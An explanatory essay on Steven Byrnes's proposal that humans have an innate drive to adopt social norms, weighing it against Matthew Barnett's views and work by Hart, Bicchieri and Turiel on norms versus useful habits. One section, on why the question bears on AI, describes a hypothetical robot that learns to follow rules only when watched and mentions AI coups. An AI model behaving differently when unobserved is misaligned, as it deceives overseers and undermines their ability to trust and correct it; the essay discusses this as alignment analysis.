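# The human drive to adopt social norms, and how norms differ from useful habits

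## The claim and the terms it uses

A social norm is a rule about what is appropriate, required or forbidden in a group, which members expect one another to follow. People treat norms differently from habits that are merely useful. A reader who always uses a bookmark will leave it out if the book is too fragile, and will think no more about it. Suppose a colleague then asks her to help him steal the money in the office cash box. Nobody will find out, and her share would cover a month's rent. The book's fragility was reason enough to skip the bookmark, but for most people the money would not be reason enough to steal. She may refuse. If she agrees, she will probably feel ashamed, and either way she is likely to think worse of the colleague for asking.

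Using a bookmark is a prudential policy, a practice that someone keeps because it is useful and drops when it is not. "Don't steal" is usually good advice too. Thieves lose jobs, friends and sometimes their liberty, so even a purely selfish person would usually not steal. It is therefore puzzling that people treat only the rule against stealing as binding.

Steven Byrnes is a physicist by training who works on AI safety and brain algorithms at the Astera Institute. In 2024, in the comments on his blog post *Against empathy-by-default*, he proposed that neurotypical people have an innate drive to pick up on social norms, adopt them as their own and feel proud of keeping them, above all where they imagine that their behaviour would impress the people they like and admire. He thinks that a small fraction of people, whom he calls sociopaths, do not feel this motivation at all. At that stage he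 supported the claim with everyday examples, such as the bookmark, and promised to discuss the neuroscience later. He later called the proposed source of the drive Approval Reward.

In the cash-box case, it matters that a colleague suggests the theft. Byrnes suspects that the idea of stealing never occurs to most people, so they never weigh it and reject it. Such a person might be honest out of habit, meaning a response that a familiar situation triggers automatically. Once a colleague has suggested stealing, she can no longer be honest simply because she never thought of it.

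### Where the dispute began

The thread started from a disagreement about empathy. Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) argued that mammals get the basic form of empathy without evolution having to build it specially. On this account, the brain learns to predict how rewarding a situation will be, and because "she is being hugged" resembles "I am being hugged", some of the good feeling attached to the second spills over to the first. Byrnes thought that any such spillover would vanish almost at once. The brain would correct its prediction as it learned that another person's hug brings it no reward, just as an adult who likes tofu doesn't keep liking feta because the two look alike. He concluded that some specific evolved mechanism must be what keeps people caring about one another for a lifetime.

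A commenter suggested that niceness might last simply because other people reward it in almost any environment. Byrnes replied by distinguishing possible explanations of kindness. Someone may be kind because it brings better food and less pain, and will then turn on you as soon as kindness stops bringing those benefits. Kindness may also come from an innate drive that makes another person's happiness rewarding in itself, in which case a change of circumstances gives no reason to stop. Byrnes rejected a third explanation, that people learn kindness pays and then over-generalise, staying kind even when it harms their interests. He also mentioned the view that self-interest is good enough because betrayal is hardly ever profitable, which he tended to associate with Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects.

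Barnett then joined the thread and stated his position himself. He wrote that in societies with working laws and institutions, most people learn that hurting others does not serve them. They come to hold this as a moral principle rather than a practical one, which is why they do not betray each other as soon as circumstances change. On this view, moral principles encode facts about which conduct is useful for "achieving our largely selfish objectives", and when the environment changes, morality eventually changes too. Barnett uses "largely selfish" broadly, for people who care overwhelmingly about themselves, their family, their friends and their tribe, in roughly that order. He grants that most people who oppose a distant genocide sincerely mind about it, though few would give up much to stop it.

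Byrnes wrote his sentence about an innate drive in reply to this. He and Barnett both accept that people hold moral principles as principles, and both expect the principles to differ between societies. They disagree about how a useful rule becomes a principle. Barnett originally said that people learn that a kind of conduct serves them and somehow come to see it as right. Byrnes objects that usefulness alone never has this effect, or people would feel guilty about not using bookmarks. He argues that the change requires something in human nature concerned with other people's opinion. Barnett later clarified that he had never meant that every useful behaviour becomes a moral one, and suggested that teaching makes the difference.

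### The vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms broadly enough to include both the ban on theft and the rule about how close to stand to someone during a conversation. These rules need not be written down. Social pressure sustains them, and it can be as slight as a step backwards when a stranger comes too near. A norm in this sense can require members of a group to do something cruel or pointless.

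A person internalises a norm when she becomes motivated to follow it for its own sake, apart from reward or punishment. Suppose a new employee leaves the office pens in the cupboard because her manager counts them. She has internalised the rule when she would leave them there even if nobody counted, and when she thinks less of a colleague who fills his bag. Her disapproval is part of the evidence because philosophers and psychologists who study norms generally hold that someone who adopts a norm applies it to other people as well as to herself, and often becomes willing to enforce it. Using a bookmark is a useful habit rather than a norm, since readers don't enforce it on each other.

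The idea of internalising a norm depends on the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic motives. A motive is instrumental when a person acts for the sake of something further, and intrinsic when she acts for the sake of the thing itself. A regular customer who tips 20 per cent so that the waiter will look after him next week has an instrumental motive, which would disappear if he were about to move abroad. A traveller who will never return but still feels that she ought to leave the 20 per cent has an intrinsic one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to point out that a person can feel motivated to follow the tipping norm and still not tip, because other motives can outweigh intrinsic ones. A single violation is therefore weak evidence about whether someone has internalised a norm.

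An innate drive is a source of motivation that evolution built into the brain. Hunger is the plainest case, since newborns want milk without being taught. Byrnes gives another example, the care of young in mice, which depends on particular hormones and on recognisable groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. In the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a part that starts out random and learns during life, including the cortex, and a part whose workings the genes specify, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. He places the social instincts in the second part and says they give rise to compassion, spite and norm-following, among much else. Calling a drive innate in this sense does not specify what a person will do because of it.

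The remaining two terms come from computer science. Reinforcement learning is learning from scores. A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it sits on command becomes more likely to sit, and engineers train software in a similar way, using numbers instead of biscuits. The reward function is the rule that determines what earns a score, which for the dog is "one biscuit for sitting when told". Byrnes points out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that programmers can write whatever rule they like. He regards innate drives as the human version, a rule produced by evolution under which eating when hungry scores well and pain scores badly. What is learned can differ from what the rule rewards. If the owner only gives biscuits in the kitchen, the dog may learn to sit only in the kitchen.

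These terms reveal an ambiguity in Byrnes's claim. He says that almost all humans are "intrinsically motivated to follow cultural norms", but also that the underlying drive concerns how one looks in the eyes of people one respects. On the usual classification, a person who follows a rule to meet other people's expectations has an instrumental motive. Byrnes responds by distinguishing what a drive responds to from what a person has in mind. Someone eating lunch wants the sandwich and need not be thinking about nutrition or survival. Similarly, Byrnes writes, people who do what their friends would admire do not experience it as seeking admiration, and would take offence at the suggestion; the action simply feels right. This position is coherent, but it makes the claim harder to test, because an experimenter can remove witnesses and punishments but would find it much harder to remove people's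 thoughts of what their friends would admire.

### What is innate, if anything is

The sentence "norm-following is innate" can mean two things. It can mean that people are born disposed to accept particular rules, such as a ban on incest. It can also mean that they are born disposed to pick up whatever rules surround them, to feel bound by those rules and to condemn people who break them. Byrnes denies that the content of norms is innate but asserts that this way of relating to them is, much as hunger is innate but a liking for rye bread is not.

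He emphatically denies this, writing in the thread under *Against empathy-by-default* that norms can be totally arbitrary. If the people he respects thought it admirable to hop backwards on one foot, he writes, he would probably think so too, and he says the same of their views on genocide. Differences between human groups give him some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Chudek, Zhao and Henrich on neighbouring groups, some of which cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others, just downstream, cooperate only in building houses and in communal rituals. Since the groups live in much the same surroundings, the difference probably comes from what each has learned from its own members. This variation is evidence against a fixed list of innate rules, but not against an innate readiness to learn rules.

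The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich had made a similar distinction in 2007. They proposed that humans have two innate mechanisms for norms. An acquisition mechanism detects cues that a norm exists, works out what it requires and passes the result to an execution mechanism. The execution mechanism stores the norm, detects when it applies and to whom, and produces the motivation to comply with it and to punish those who do not. All the stored norms come from the surrounding society, which would explain why every known culture has norms but the norms differ so much. Sripada and Stich propose mechanisms specific to norms, whereas Byrnes derives norm-following from a more general wish to be liked and admired.

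Both halves of this picture are disputed. John Mikhail and others, who compare moral development to learning a first language, suggest that a few norms may be innate, perhaps those against incest and intentional harm. The psychologist Celia Heyes holds that the specialised part of norm psychology, which supports explicit thought and talk about rules, is a product of culture that children acquire much as they acquire reading.

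Byrnes also qualifies his denial. People have other innate drives, to avoid pain, eat when hungry and bond with friends, and over time these push a society's norms towards rules that suit those drives. Other forces push the opposite way, which is how religious fasting and painful initiation rites can become widespread. A norm could therefore exist in every society without being innate, just because people everywhere dislike being hurt.

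This distinction affects which objections count against Byrnes's claim. Barnett says that human morality is not really "in our DNA", and points out that people would probably come to think it wrong to hurt animals if slaughter became illegal and taboo. Byrnes can accept the point about animals, because his claim is about how people would adopt the new rule, take pride in keeping it and feel disgust at those who still ate meat. To refute him, a critic would have to show that people learn to respond to rules in these ways, or that they sometimes come to condemn departures from a useful practice when nobody else's opinion is involved.

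### Why the question bears on AI

Engineers who build an AI system that learns from rewards choose what it finds rewarding, and they can leave out anything like a human social drive. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes imagines an owner who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following rules. Byrnes argues that the robot would come to want to be noticed following rules, and could still break them when nobody was watching. If a drive makes humans follow norms, a system without that drive may learn the behaviour but not the motive. Barnett is less worried because he expects the constraints that keep people from staging coups and revolts to work on AIs too. Byrnes replies that those constraints work on humans partly because nearly all police officers, judges and soldiers already care about the norms they enforce.

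## What separates a social norm from a useful habit

Suppose that most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturday nights, and that most of the men take off their hats when they enter a church. Someone who only recorded what people did would see no obvious difference between the two patterns, but the town has a rule only about the hats. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used these examples in the chapter *Sovereign and Subject* of *The Concept of Law* (1961) to explain what a group needs, beyond a shared habit, to have a rule.

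Hart came to the question through the theory of the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who described law as the commands of a sovereign whom the population habitually obeys. Hart imagines a king, Rex, whose subjects have habitually obeyed him throughout a long reign. When Rex dies and his son issues an order, nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying the son, but in an ordinary monarchy his first order is already law. Hart concludes that the subjects must have accepted a rule of succession while Rex was alive, and that obeying one man out of habit, for however long, does not amount to accepting a rule.

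### Criticism, and good reasons for it

In a town where people usually go out on Saturday, a man who stays at home departs from a habit, and nobody need object. If he keeps his hat on in church, he breaks a norm, and people press him to take it off. They consider the lapse itself a good reason to criticise him, and those they criticise agree, except for a minority of hardened offenders.

Hart adds that at least some members of the group must regard the behaviour as a standard for everyone. He calls this the "internal aspect" of rules and illustrates it with chess. Players all move the queen in the same way, but each also has views about how everybody should move it, and will say "you ought not to have done that" to an opponent who moves it like a knight. A shared habit requires no such views. The people in the cinema need not even know that the rest of the town goes there on Saturdays.

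For Hart, this attitude requires people to criticise others and themselves by the standard, and to admit that such criticism is justified. People who accept a rule often say that they "feel bound" by it, but Hart holds that such feelings are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a rule to exist. His account therefore helps to identify a norm without settling what motivates people to keep it. Byrnes's proposal is about that motive, particularly pride. A group could pass all of Hart's tests even if its members took no pride in keeping their rules.

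One objection to using criticism as the mark of a rule is that people also criticise others for ignoring good reasons to act. Thomas Adams (2021) discusses this objection, which began with the philosopher Geoffrey Warnock, in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*. People generally step back from the kerb when a lorry passes, and they will tell off a companion who doesn't. No rule requires them to step back, but there is nearly always a good reason to, and that is why they do it.

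Wearing comfortable shoes is more like the kerb example than the hat example. If a friend sets out on a ten-mile walk in shoes that pinch, the others will probably criticise her choice, but they are not enforcing a norm. Adams offers two replies on Hart's behalf. The first is that people adjust finely to reasons, stepping further back from a bigger or faster lorry, whereas a pedestrian signal means only "walk" or "don't walk". The second is that Hart was probably trying only to distinguish rules from habits, and distinguishing rules from widely accepted reasons would take further work. Byrnes's argument needs that further work, because people wear comfortable shoes for a reason.

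Some private policies are as inflexible as social norms. A traveller may refuse ever to check in a suitcase, whatever the airline or the length of the trip, without thinking that anyone else is obliged to do the same. The way people criticise a lapse is therefore a better guide than inflexibility. Someone who steps into traffic is told "you'll get hit", which warns of a consequence, while a man who wears a hat in church is told "we take our hats off here", which cites a rule. If friends tell a walker that her shoes will pinch and she shows that they don't, the friends have no complaint left. If the man in church explains that his head is cold, he is offering an excuse for breaking the rule, which the congregation may or may not accept.

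People use "ought" for both norms and useful habits, which obscures the difference. Adams borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between an "ought" that appeals to a rule, as in "you ought to move a bishop diagonally", and one that appeals to reasons, as in "you ought to think about your long-term future". "You ought to wear comfortable shoes" also appeals to reasons. But Parfit's distinction is not the same as Byrnes's. Adams's other example of appealing to reasons is telling a friend to think more about the concerns of others, which is moral advice. Byrnes would group most moral convictions with the hats, since he thinks people acquire both from those they respect.

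### What people expect of one another

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains norms through people's reasons for acting rather than their reactions to others. In her account, people have a conditional preference for following a norm, meaning that they prefer to follow it provided that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that those others expect them to. Some people comply because they see this expectation as legitimate, while others also need to believe that they would be punished for breaking the rule.

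Bicchieri's chapter *Diagnosing Norms*, in *Norms in the Wild* (2017), contrasts social norms with habits and customs. When it rains, people on a street put up umbrellas because each wants to stay dry, and each would do the same on an empty street. A mother follows a social norm if she hits her child because the neighbours hit theirs and she fears they would look down on her for being soft. She may dislike hitting him, and would lose her reason to do it if she came to believe that the neighbours had stopped and now disapproved.

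Wearing comfortable shoes is a custom in this sense, since a person living alone on an island would still do it to avoid blisters. Bicchieri also separates social norms from two other practices that depend on other people. People follow fashions because they want to match what others do, or what one admired celebrity does. Conventions, such as traffic rules, are lasting practices that people also follow to match others. In both cases, people already want to conform, given what everyone else is doing. Social norms, such as those of fairness and cooperation, mostly apply where a person could gain by breaking the rule at the group's expense.

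Bicchieri classes moral injunctions, like customs, as independent of other people. Her example is someone who keeps the Jewish dietary laws whether or not other Jews do. Her main division therefore groups carrying an umbrella with following a strict conscience, which fits awkwardly with Byrnes's scheme because he wants to contrast them. To separate them, Bicchieri needs a further distinction between believing that something is unwise and believing that it is wrong.

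People can internalise a norm and still follow it only on condition that others expect it, if changes in those expectations affect them slowly. The two ideas seem to conflict because someone whose compliance is conditional should drop the norm when the expectation goes, whereas someone who has internalised it would keep following it when alone. But a woman who moves to a new city and makes new friends may come, over several years, to share their horror of wasting food, and she will then scrape out the jar even when she is alone in the kitchen. Another change of friends might eventually alter her attitude, but a single evening alone would not be long enough to do so.

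A practice can also change category over time, and different communities can follow it for different reasons. Bicchieri notes that wearing a white wedding dress went from a custom to a social norm and back to a custom. She also describes two imaginary communities that marry off their daughters at puberty under strong social pressure, only one of which believes that its religion commands the marriages. Safe schools and jobs for girls might change minds in either community, but she expects the religious belief to be much harder to shift because it does not depend on what the neighbours think.

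*Explaining Norms* (2013), by Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood, separates norms from behaviour altogether. It distinguishes a norm from a practice, which is something that members of a group regularly do. A norm consists of normative attitudes, meaning judgements that people ought or ought not to do something, together with a general awareness in the group that others share them. On this view, if everyone in an office thinks it wrong to answer email during meetings and knows that the others think so, the office has a norm against it, even if nearly everyone does it anyway. Hart would not count this as a norm, because he required the behaviour itself to be general.

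The reverse case, a practice without a norm, is the important one for Byrnes. Everybody in the office might wear comfortable shoes for forty years without anyone thinking the others were obliged to. On Brennan and colleagues' account, this would not be a norm, however useful the practice was.

Norms and habits cannot be told apart by whether they serve the group or the individual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, a norm's useful functions alone cannot explain it, and many norms persist despite being inefficient or even widely unpopular. Bicchieri points out that even when a norm benefits its followers, they are mostly unaware of the benefit and conform for other reasons.

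### Two meanings of "useful habit"

In ordinary speech, a useful habit can be something a person does automatically or something she sensibly chooses to do each time. Psychologists use "habit" only for the automatic kind, and they test for it with a method called devaluation. They take an action that normally brings something good, make the result worthless, and see whether the person continues. Someone acting for the sake of the result should stop once she knows it has lost its value, but someone acting from habit may continue because the familiar situation triggers the action.

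In an experiment reported in *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave people in a cinema popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who did not usually eat popcorn at the cinema ate less of it when it was stale. Those with a strong habit of eating it there ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they did not like the stale popcorn. When the researchers moved the test to a meeting room and showed music videos, people with the same habit also ate less of the stale popcorn, so the habit depended on the cinema setting.

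Besides the bookmark, Byrnes mentions wearing shoes that fit and sleeping in one's bed instead of on the floor beside it. All three are prudential policies that he says people would drop with "no hesitation". A person who followed them in this way would pass the devaluation test that the popcorn eaters failed.

He deals separately with automatic behaviour, such as that of people who are honest only because stealing never occurs to them. His own example is that he had not shredded all the cash in his wallet that day, an idea that had never crossed his mind. He calls such habits very fragile.

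Real people do not separate the two so cleanly. A reader who has used bookmarks for thirty years may slip one into a fragile old book before she remembers that she shouldn't. In that moment she is acting out of habit in the psychologist's sense, and Byrnes's "no hesitation" is too strong to describe her. But when she notices, she takes the bookmark out and feels at most a little silly, not torn between protecting the book and a duty to use the bookmark.

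A single action can also be both a habit and obedience to a rule. Hart gives the example of driving on the left, a law that the English obey by habit. Paying taxes is different, because people may do it regularly for decades without its ever becoming effortless. So we can't tell whether someone has a norm from how easily she obeys a rule. A man who takes off his hat in an empty church might simply be used to doing so. We would learn more by pointing out to him that the church was empty and cold, and seeing whether he put the hat back on.

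### Four tests and five examples

These accounts suggest that we can tell a norm from a habit by whether the behaviour continues after it stops being useful, whether people keep doing it when nobody is watching, how they react when someone else deviates, and how it feels to comply.

People follow a prudential policy, even in private, for as long as it is useful to them, and someone who ignores it will get advice at most. A habit in the psychologist's sense may outlast its usefulness, whether the person is alone or with others, but the person hardly notices it and has no reason to care whether others share it. An internalised norm can also outlast its usefulness, but people who hold it disapprove of others who break it and feel guilty when they break it themselves.

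Everyday experience suggests the following answers for five familiar practices, although people vary.

| Practice | When it stops being useful | When nobody watches | When someone else deviates | How compliance feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing comfortable shoes | People change their shoes | They still wear them | Advice or sympathy | Comfortable, with no sense of virtue |
| Wearing high heels under a dress code | Sore feet are not accepted as an excuse | Many people slip them off under the desk | Remarks, perhaps a reprimand | A nuisance to some, a source of pride to others |
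| Wearing a seat belt | Many skip it when moving a car a few metres | Most still wear it, since it works without witnesses | A warning, or blame if the passenger is a child | Automatic, with some unease when it is missing |
| Not smoking | Those who abstain for their health lose their reason, while those who think it a vice do not | Most non-smokers still abstain | Concern for the smoker, or disapproval | Usually unnoticed, sometimes a matter of pride |
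| Driving on the right | Drivers switch sides in England, with a few slips | Most keep right on an empty road | Alarm and anger, perhaps a fine | Usually unnoticed |

A group can have a norm that some of its members have not internalised. If colleagues treat wearing trainers as a lapse, the office has a norm about shoes. A woman who slips off her heels under the desk, and who would buy flat shoes the day the company dropped the dress code, follows the norm but has not internalised it. Her colleague, who also follows it, may feel underdressed in flat shoes even when she works late and alone. Byrnes's proposed drive is needed to explain only the colleague's case.

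Wearing a seat belt is partly a useful habit and partly a social norm. A driver who tells an adult passenger "you'll go through the windscreen" is giving advice. If a four-year-old rides unbelted, other people will blame the driver, even if the journey ends safely. Whether the law requires seat belts doesn't determine whether wearing them is a social norm. Adams describes an imaginary society in which people evade taxes and celebrate doing so, although the tax laws remain valid. A government could likewise pass a seat-belt law in a country where passengers thought wearing a belt was cowardly.

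People can abstain from smoking because of different attitudes. Bicchieri notes that a person may disapprove of smoking because it is bad for the smoker, which is a prudential judgement. In the past, many people condemned women who smoked because they took it as a sign of debauchery. A harmless cigarette would have removed the health objection, but people would still have condemned women for smoking. Smoking can also be a habit in the psychologist's sense, as when a smoker lights up after dinner long after she has stopped enjoying it, though addiction makes smoking a poor example of habit alone.

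Driving on the right is the most mixed case of the five. It is a habit for experienced drivers, a convention because everybody wants to drive on the side others use, and the law in most countries. A French driver who arrives in Dover moves to the left without feeling that she has betrayed a principle. But in either country she would be furious with someone who drove towards her on the wrong side, because they would be endangering other people.

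Of the four tests, how people react when others deviate probably best distinguishes norms from habits, since both can continue in private and after they stop being useful. This test is worse at distinguishing norms from policies unless one also listens to what the critics say, as the kerb example showed. How compliance feels is the least reliable test, because a well-established norm may produce no feeling until somebody breaks it and, as Hart pointed out, people can accept a rule without feeling bound by it.

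### Moral rules and conventions

When Byrnes introduced the example of shoes, he wrote that people think of such practices as good ideas and "not moral rules". But most people don't consider the rule about hats in church a moral rule either, and it is still a norm. His argument requires a contrast between all norms, moral or not, and practices that are not norms.

In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), the psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished two kinds of norm: moral rules, such as the ban on hitting people, and conventions, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school. He proposed that people regard a moral violation as serious and as wrong everywhere, whatever anyone in authority says, and justify that judgment by appealing to harm, fairness or rights. They regard a conventional violation as less serious, and as wrong only where local rules forbid it. Researchers typically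 ask whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. People tend to answer yes for the pyjamas and no for the hitting, and even young children make this distinction.

Daniel Kelly and colleagues challenged this in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007). They suspected that the pattern looked clear because researchers had mostly asked about playground harms, so they asked adults about more serious ones. In one case, a ship's officer whips a sailor. One version is set three hundred years ago, when whipping was legal and nearly everyone approved of it, and another in modern times. Whipping hurts as much in either period, so on Turiel's account people should have condemned both, but many more participants accepted the whipping in the historical version.

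This result may instead mean that participants applied one moral rule to two different situations. They may have thought that sailors of the time knew what they were signing up for, or that an officer had no other way to keep a ship safe. Even so, the study shows that judgements about serious harm can vary with time and local custom more than Turiel's scheme suggests.

Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water before drinking it. Many judged this wrong even if the host allowed it, although it harmed nobody and broke only a rule of etiquette. Westra and Andrews report in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* that such findings led a number of researchers to doubt whether moral thinking is a distinct psychological kind. Many of them turned to studying social norms in general, which include norms about harm and fairness but also about queueing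 at the grocery and the right way to prepare food.

Byrnes's proposed drive covers both moral rules and conventions, the two kinds of rule Turiel distinguishes, since Byrnes explains opposition to genocide and a fashion for hopping backwards in the same way. If Turiel is right that people treat the two kinds very differently, the drive cannot explain the difference by itself. Some other motive, such as distress at another person's pain, would have to explain why people treat moral rules as independent of authority, and Byrnes does allow for other innate motives. The whipping study fits his account more easily but gives it only limited support, because the participants were modern people making allowances for an old norm, and nothing suggests that they had internalised it.

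Brennan and colleagues distinguish moral norms from social norms by what people base their attitudes on. Someone who holds a social norm would defend it partly by pointing to what her group does ("that's how we behave here"), while someone who holds a moral norm does not rely on any such practice. Adams discusses an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a vegetarian in a society of meat eaters. The vegetarian can say that her neighbours have a duty not to kill animals, even though she knows that no social norm forbids it. Cases like hers are hard for any theory that traces moral conviction to the surrounding society to explain. Byrnes could answer that the vegetarian has other people in mind, perhaps a few friends or an author she admires, but he would have to show that such people exist in each case.

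His account also assumes that one kind of motive lies behind most norm-following. Westra and Andrews doubt that any single mechanism does. They recommend first identifying norms as patterns of conformity within a community that are maintained partly by social pressure, and then investigating the causes case by case. They expect the causes to differ between norms and between individuals. They mention several possible motives, including trusting that others know better, seeking praise, feeling obliged to meet expectations, and acting on independently held values. Four people in the same queue could each have a different one of these motives, and Byrnes's drive would most naturally explain the person who hopes for praise and the person who feels obliged.

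## The comfortable-shoes argument, premise by premise

Byrnes inferred his single drive from the difference between stealing and wearing tight shoes. He was responding to a claim by Barnett.

Barnett begins with incentives. Where theft is illegal, a person who wants money generally has to get a job, which means doing something that others will pay for. Not every society has such incentives. If the authorities never penalised shoplifters, he writes, everyone else would bear large costs. But he thinks that in "modern prosperous societies during peacetime" people, even psychopaths, usually benefit more from helping others than from hurting them.

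Barnett thinks people who learn this come to hold it as a moral principle, so they don't turn on each other as soon as conditions change. Suppose a power cut disables the tills and cameras in a supermarket. A customer who has learned only that thieves get caught now has a reason to fill her bag, while one who has learned that theft is wrong leaves her money on the counter. If the cameras stayed off for years, Barnett would expect even the second customer's principles to weaken. Psychologists have tested the related idea that people carry cooperative habits from daily life into situations where cooperating doesn't benefit them.

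Barnett claims that a person's surroundings are usually a better guide than her DNA to which morality she will adopt. He does not say that genes are irrelevant. He calls the causes complicated and accepts that people vary in their capacity for empathy and in how deeply they internalise principles.

Byrnes accepts that selfish parties can deal honestly with each other. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, he points out that companies cooperate all the time without caring about one another's profits. They sign detailed contracts, leave money with a third party until both sides have delivered, inspect each other's audited accounts and ask around about a partner's record. But he disputes Barnett's explanation of the customer who pays during the power cut, and asks how "stealing doesn't pay" became "stealing is wrong".

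### The argument in five steps

In the thread, Byrnes makes his case in a single paragraph, which contains roughly these steps:

1. If being generally useful were enough to turn a practice into a moral rule, people would moralise wearing comfortable shoes, using bookmarks and sleeping in beds.
2. They do not moralise these practices. They think of them as good ideas, and drop them as soon as they become bad ideas.
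3. What sets the moralised practices apart is that other people will think better or worse of someone for keeping or breaking them.
4. So people relate to social norms in a special way, which doesn't follow simply from having goals and learning how to achieve them.
5. This special way of relating to norms is partly innate.

In this argument, to moralise a practice is to feel bound by it and to condemn people who don't follow it. The term has to cover rules about hats in church as well as rules against theft.

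If the first two steps are true, a behaviour's usefulness is not enough to make people moralise it. Barnett agreed, and said he had meant only that people moralise some of the behaviours that serve them, without specifying which. Byrnes had therefore refuted a claim that Barnett didn't hold. But Barnett still has to explain why people moralise honesty and not the use of bookmarks, since both are useful.

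### Useful practices that people do moralise

Byrnes chose easy examples, because nobody is tempted to wear shoes a size too small, whereas people are often tempted to take things from shops without paying. Someone defending the importance of usefulness could say that people moralise a useful practice only when they are often tempted to abandon it, since a sense of duty would then help them keep it up.

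Regular exercise seems to fit this suggestion. It is useful and tempting to skip, and it mainly benefits the person who does it. Yet many people feel guilty about missing two weeks at the gym, and some look down on those who never go. Byrnes could answer that other people's opinions are still involved, because many people admire a fit body and the discipline it takes.

Backing up computer files is as tedious as exercise and as easy to put off, but few people admire anyone for doing it. Someone who loses a year of photographs feels foolish, and probably furious with herself, but is unlikely to feel that she has done wrong. So the temptation to skip a useful practice doesn't seem to be enough to turn it into a rule.

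The risk in defending Byrnes this way is that, with enough ingenuity, he could find an admiring audience for any practice. If a software engineer felt ashamed of her missing backups, Byrnes could say that her colleagues admire people who make them. To test the claim fairly, a researcher would have to ask people which practices they admire in others before finding out which ones they feel guilty about neglecting.

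Byrnes's test for a mere good idea, that people drop it without hesitation, also needs care, because people can change their behaviour overnight and still hold a norm that permits the change. In the comments on *Against empathy-by-default*, he recalls that driving a car was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him throughout his childhood, but that he began driving without a second thought when he was old enough. He takes this to show that people don't carry the lessons of childhood into situations where they no longer apply. But the taboo was on children driving, so he never broke it, and he might well be appalled to see a twelve-year-old at the wheel.

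### Other people's opinions, or harm to other people

A more obvious difference between shoes and theft is that someone who wears tight shoes hurts her own feet, while a thief hurts somebody else. Perhaps people moralise the practices that protect others, and think badly of thieves only because thieves do harm. Byrnes's three examples can't rule this out, because shoes, bookmarks and beds affect only the person who uses them, and nobody else has strong feelings about them either.

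To choose between the two explanations, we need cases in which people disapprove of something harmless or accept something harmful. In fashion, for example, a fifteen-year-old who wears the wrong trainers to school harms no one, but his classmates may mock him for weeks, and he may feel ashamed before any of them says anything.

Another such case adapts one of Byrnes's examples. At home, a woman with a bad back can sleep on the floor beside her bed without worrying about it. If she does the same as a guest, she will probably worry about offending the host who made up the bed for her, and may rumple the sheets in the morning so that he doesn't notice. A bed is no more useful to her there than at home, but she minds leaving it unused because her host might mind.

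Conversely, slaughter harms animals, yet Barnett observes that very few people think it wrong to hurt them, mainly because slaughter is legal and widely accepted. Even if most people don't count harm to animals, they largely learn whose suffering counts from those around them, as Barnett's prediction about a society with a taboo on slaughter implies. In all these cases, people's reactions follow local opinion more closely than they follow harm.

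Harm may still explain why people treat some norms as more serious than others. The classmates think the boy in the wrong trainers is ridiculous rather than wicked, and they would think much worse of him if he stole a pair. Byrnes can accept this, since he believes people have innate motives of compassion as well as a wish to be admired. But harm can't explain why schoolchildren have norms about trainers at all.

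A rival explanation for people's dislike of harmless breaches comes from *Deviancy Aversion and Social Norms* (Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that a general discomfort with broken patterns helps to sustain norms. The paper reports five studies with 2,390 participants in total. In the first, people who disliked broken patterns of simple geometric shapes also tended to feel worse about norm violations, and said that they followed norms more themselves. A triangle out of line doesn't affect anyone's reputation, so if the wrong trainers bother people for the same reason that the triangle does, some of the disapproval that Byrnes attributes to a social drive has a different source.

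A dislike of broken patterns is unlikely to be the full explanation. The first study found a correlation, and a third trait, such as a liking for order, could cause both reactions. The dislike would also apply to Byrnes's harmless private practices. A man who sleeps on the floor beside a good bed breaks a very regular pattern, but his friends would find him odd and hardly blame him.

The step about other people's opinions also has a weakness, because people can care about being admired for something without moralising it. A sprinter, for example, can take pride in her speed and care a great deal what other athletes think of it without believing that slow runners have broken a rule. A wish to be admired might be necessary for moralisation, but Byrnes needs something more to explain why people see dishonesty as a violation and slowness as only a shortcoming.

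### Barnett's two proposals

After agreeing that people moralise only some useful behaviour, Barnett made two suggestions about which behaviour they moralise. The first was that people moralise whatever others teach them to see in moral terms. For example, parents teach children that it is wrong to punch someone in the face, but nobody teaches them that it is wrong to shred a dollar of their own, so they grow up thinking of that as merely stupid. He said this fit with Byrnes's idea of a drive to notice and internalise norms, but admitted that it left much unexplained, since we would still need to know why adults teach only some behaviour in moral terms.

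Parents teach many useful practices that children never moralise. A father may tell his daughter every winter morning for ten years to wear a coat, and she will grow up with no sense that going without one is wrong. Teaching something in moral terms must therefore involve more than repeating it. Presumably it involves being disappointed in a child who hits her brother, and proud of her when she admits it. If so, much of moral teaching is showing children what other people will think of them, and the proposal is closer to Byrnes's view than it first appears.

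Barnett's second suggestion was that people who hold honesty as a moral principle can make more credible commitments. If your neighbour believes that stealing is wrong, you can safely leave her your keys. If she refrains only because stealing rarely benefits her, you have to wonder whether it might while you are away. Barnett suspected that we moralise behaviour when it both affects our own interests and matters for earning other people's trust. This proposal handles Byrnes's examples well, because people don't need reassurance about a neighbour's bookmarks. Barnett called it his best guess about the rough outlines of human morality.

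Byrnes makes a similar point about companies in *Response to nostalgebraist*. Firms that depend on contracts have to call their lawyers back whenever anything changes. Two firms that really cared about each other's profits, to the right extent, could avoid some of this trouble, and both would be better off. But he adds that an arrangement can be better for everyone and still not come about, because the worse arrangement may be the only stable one.

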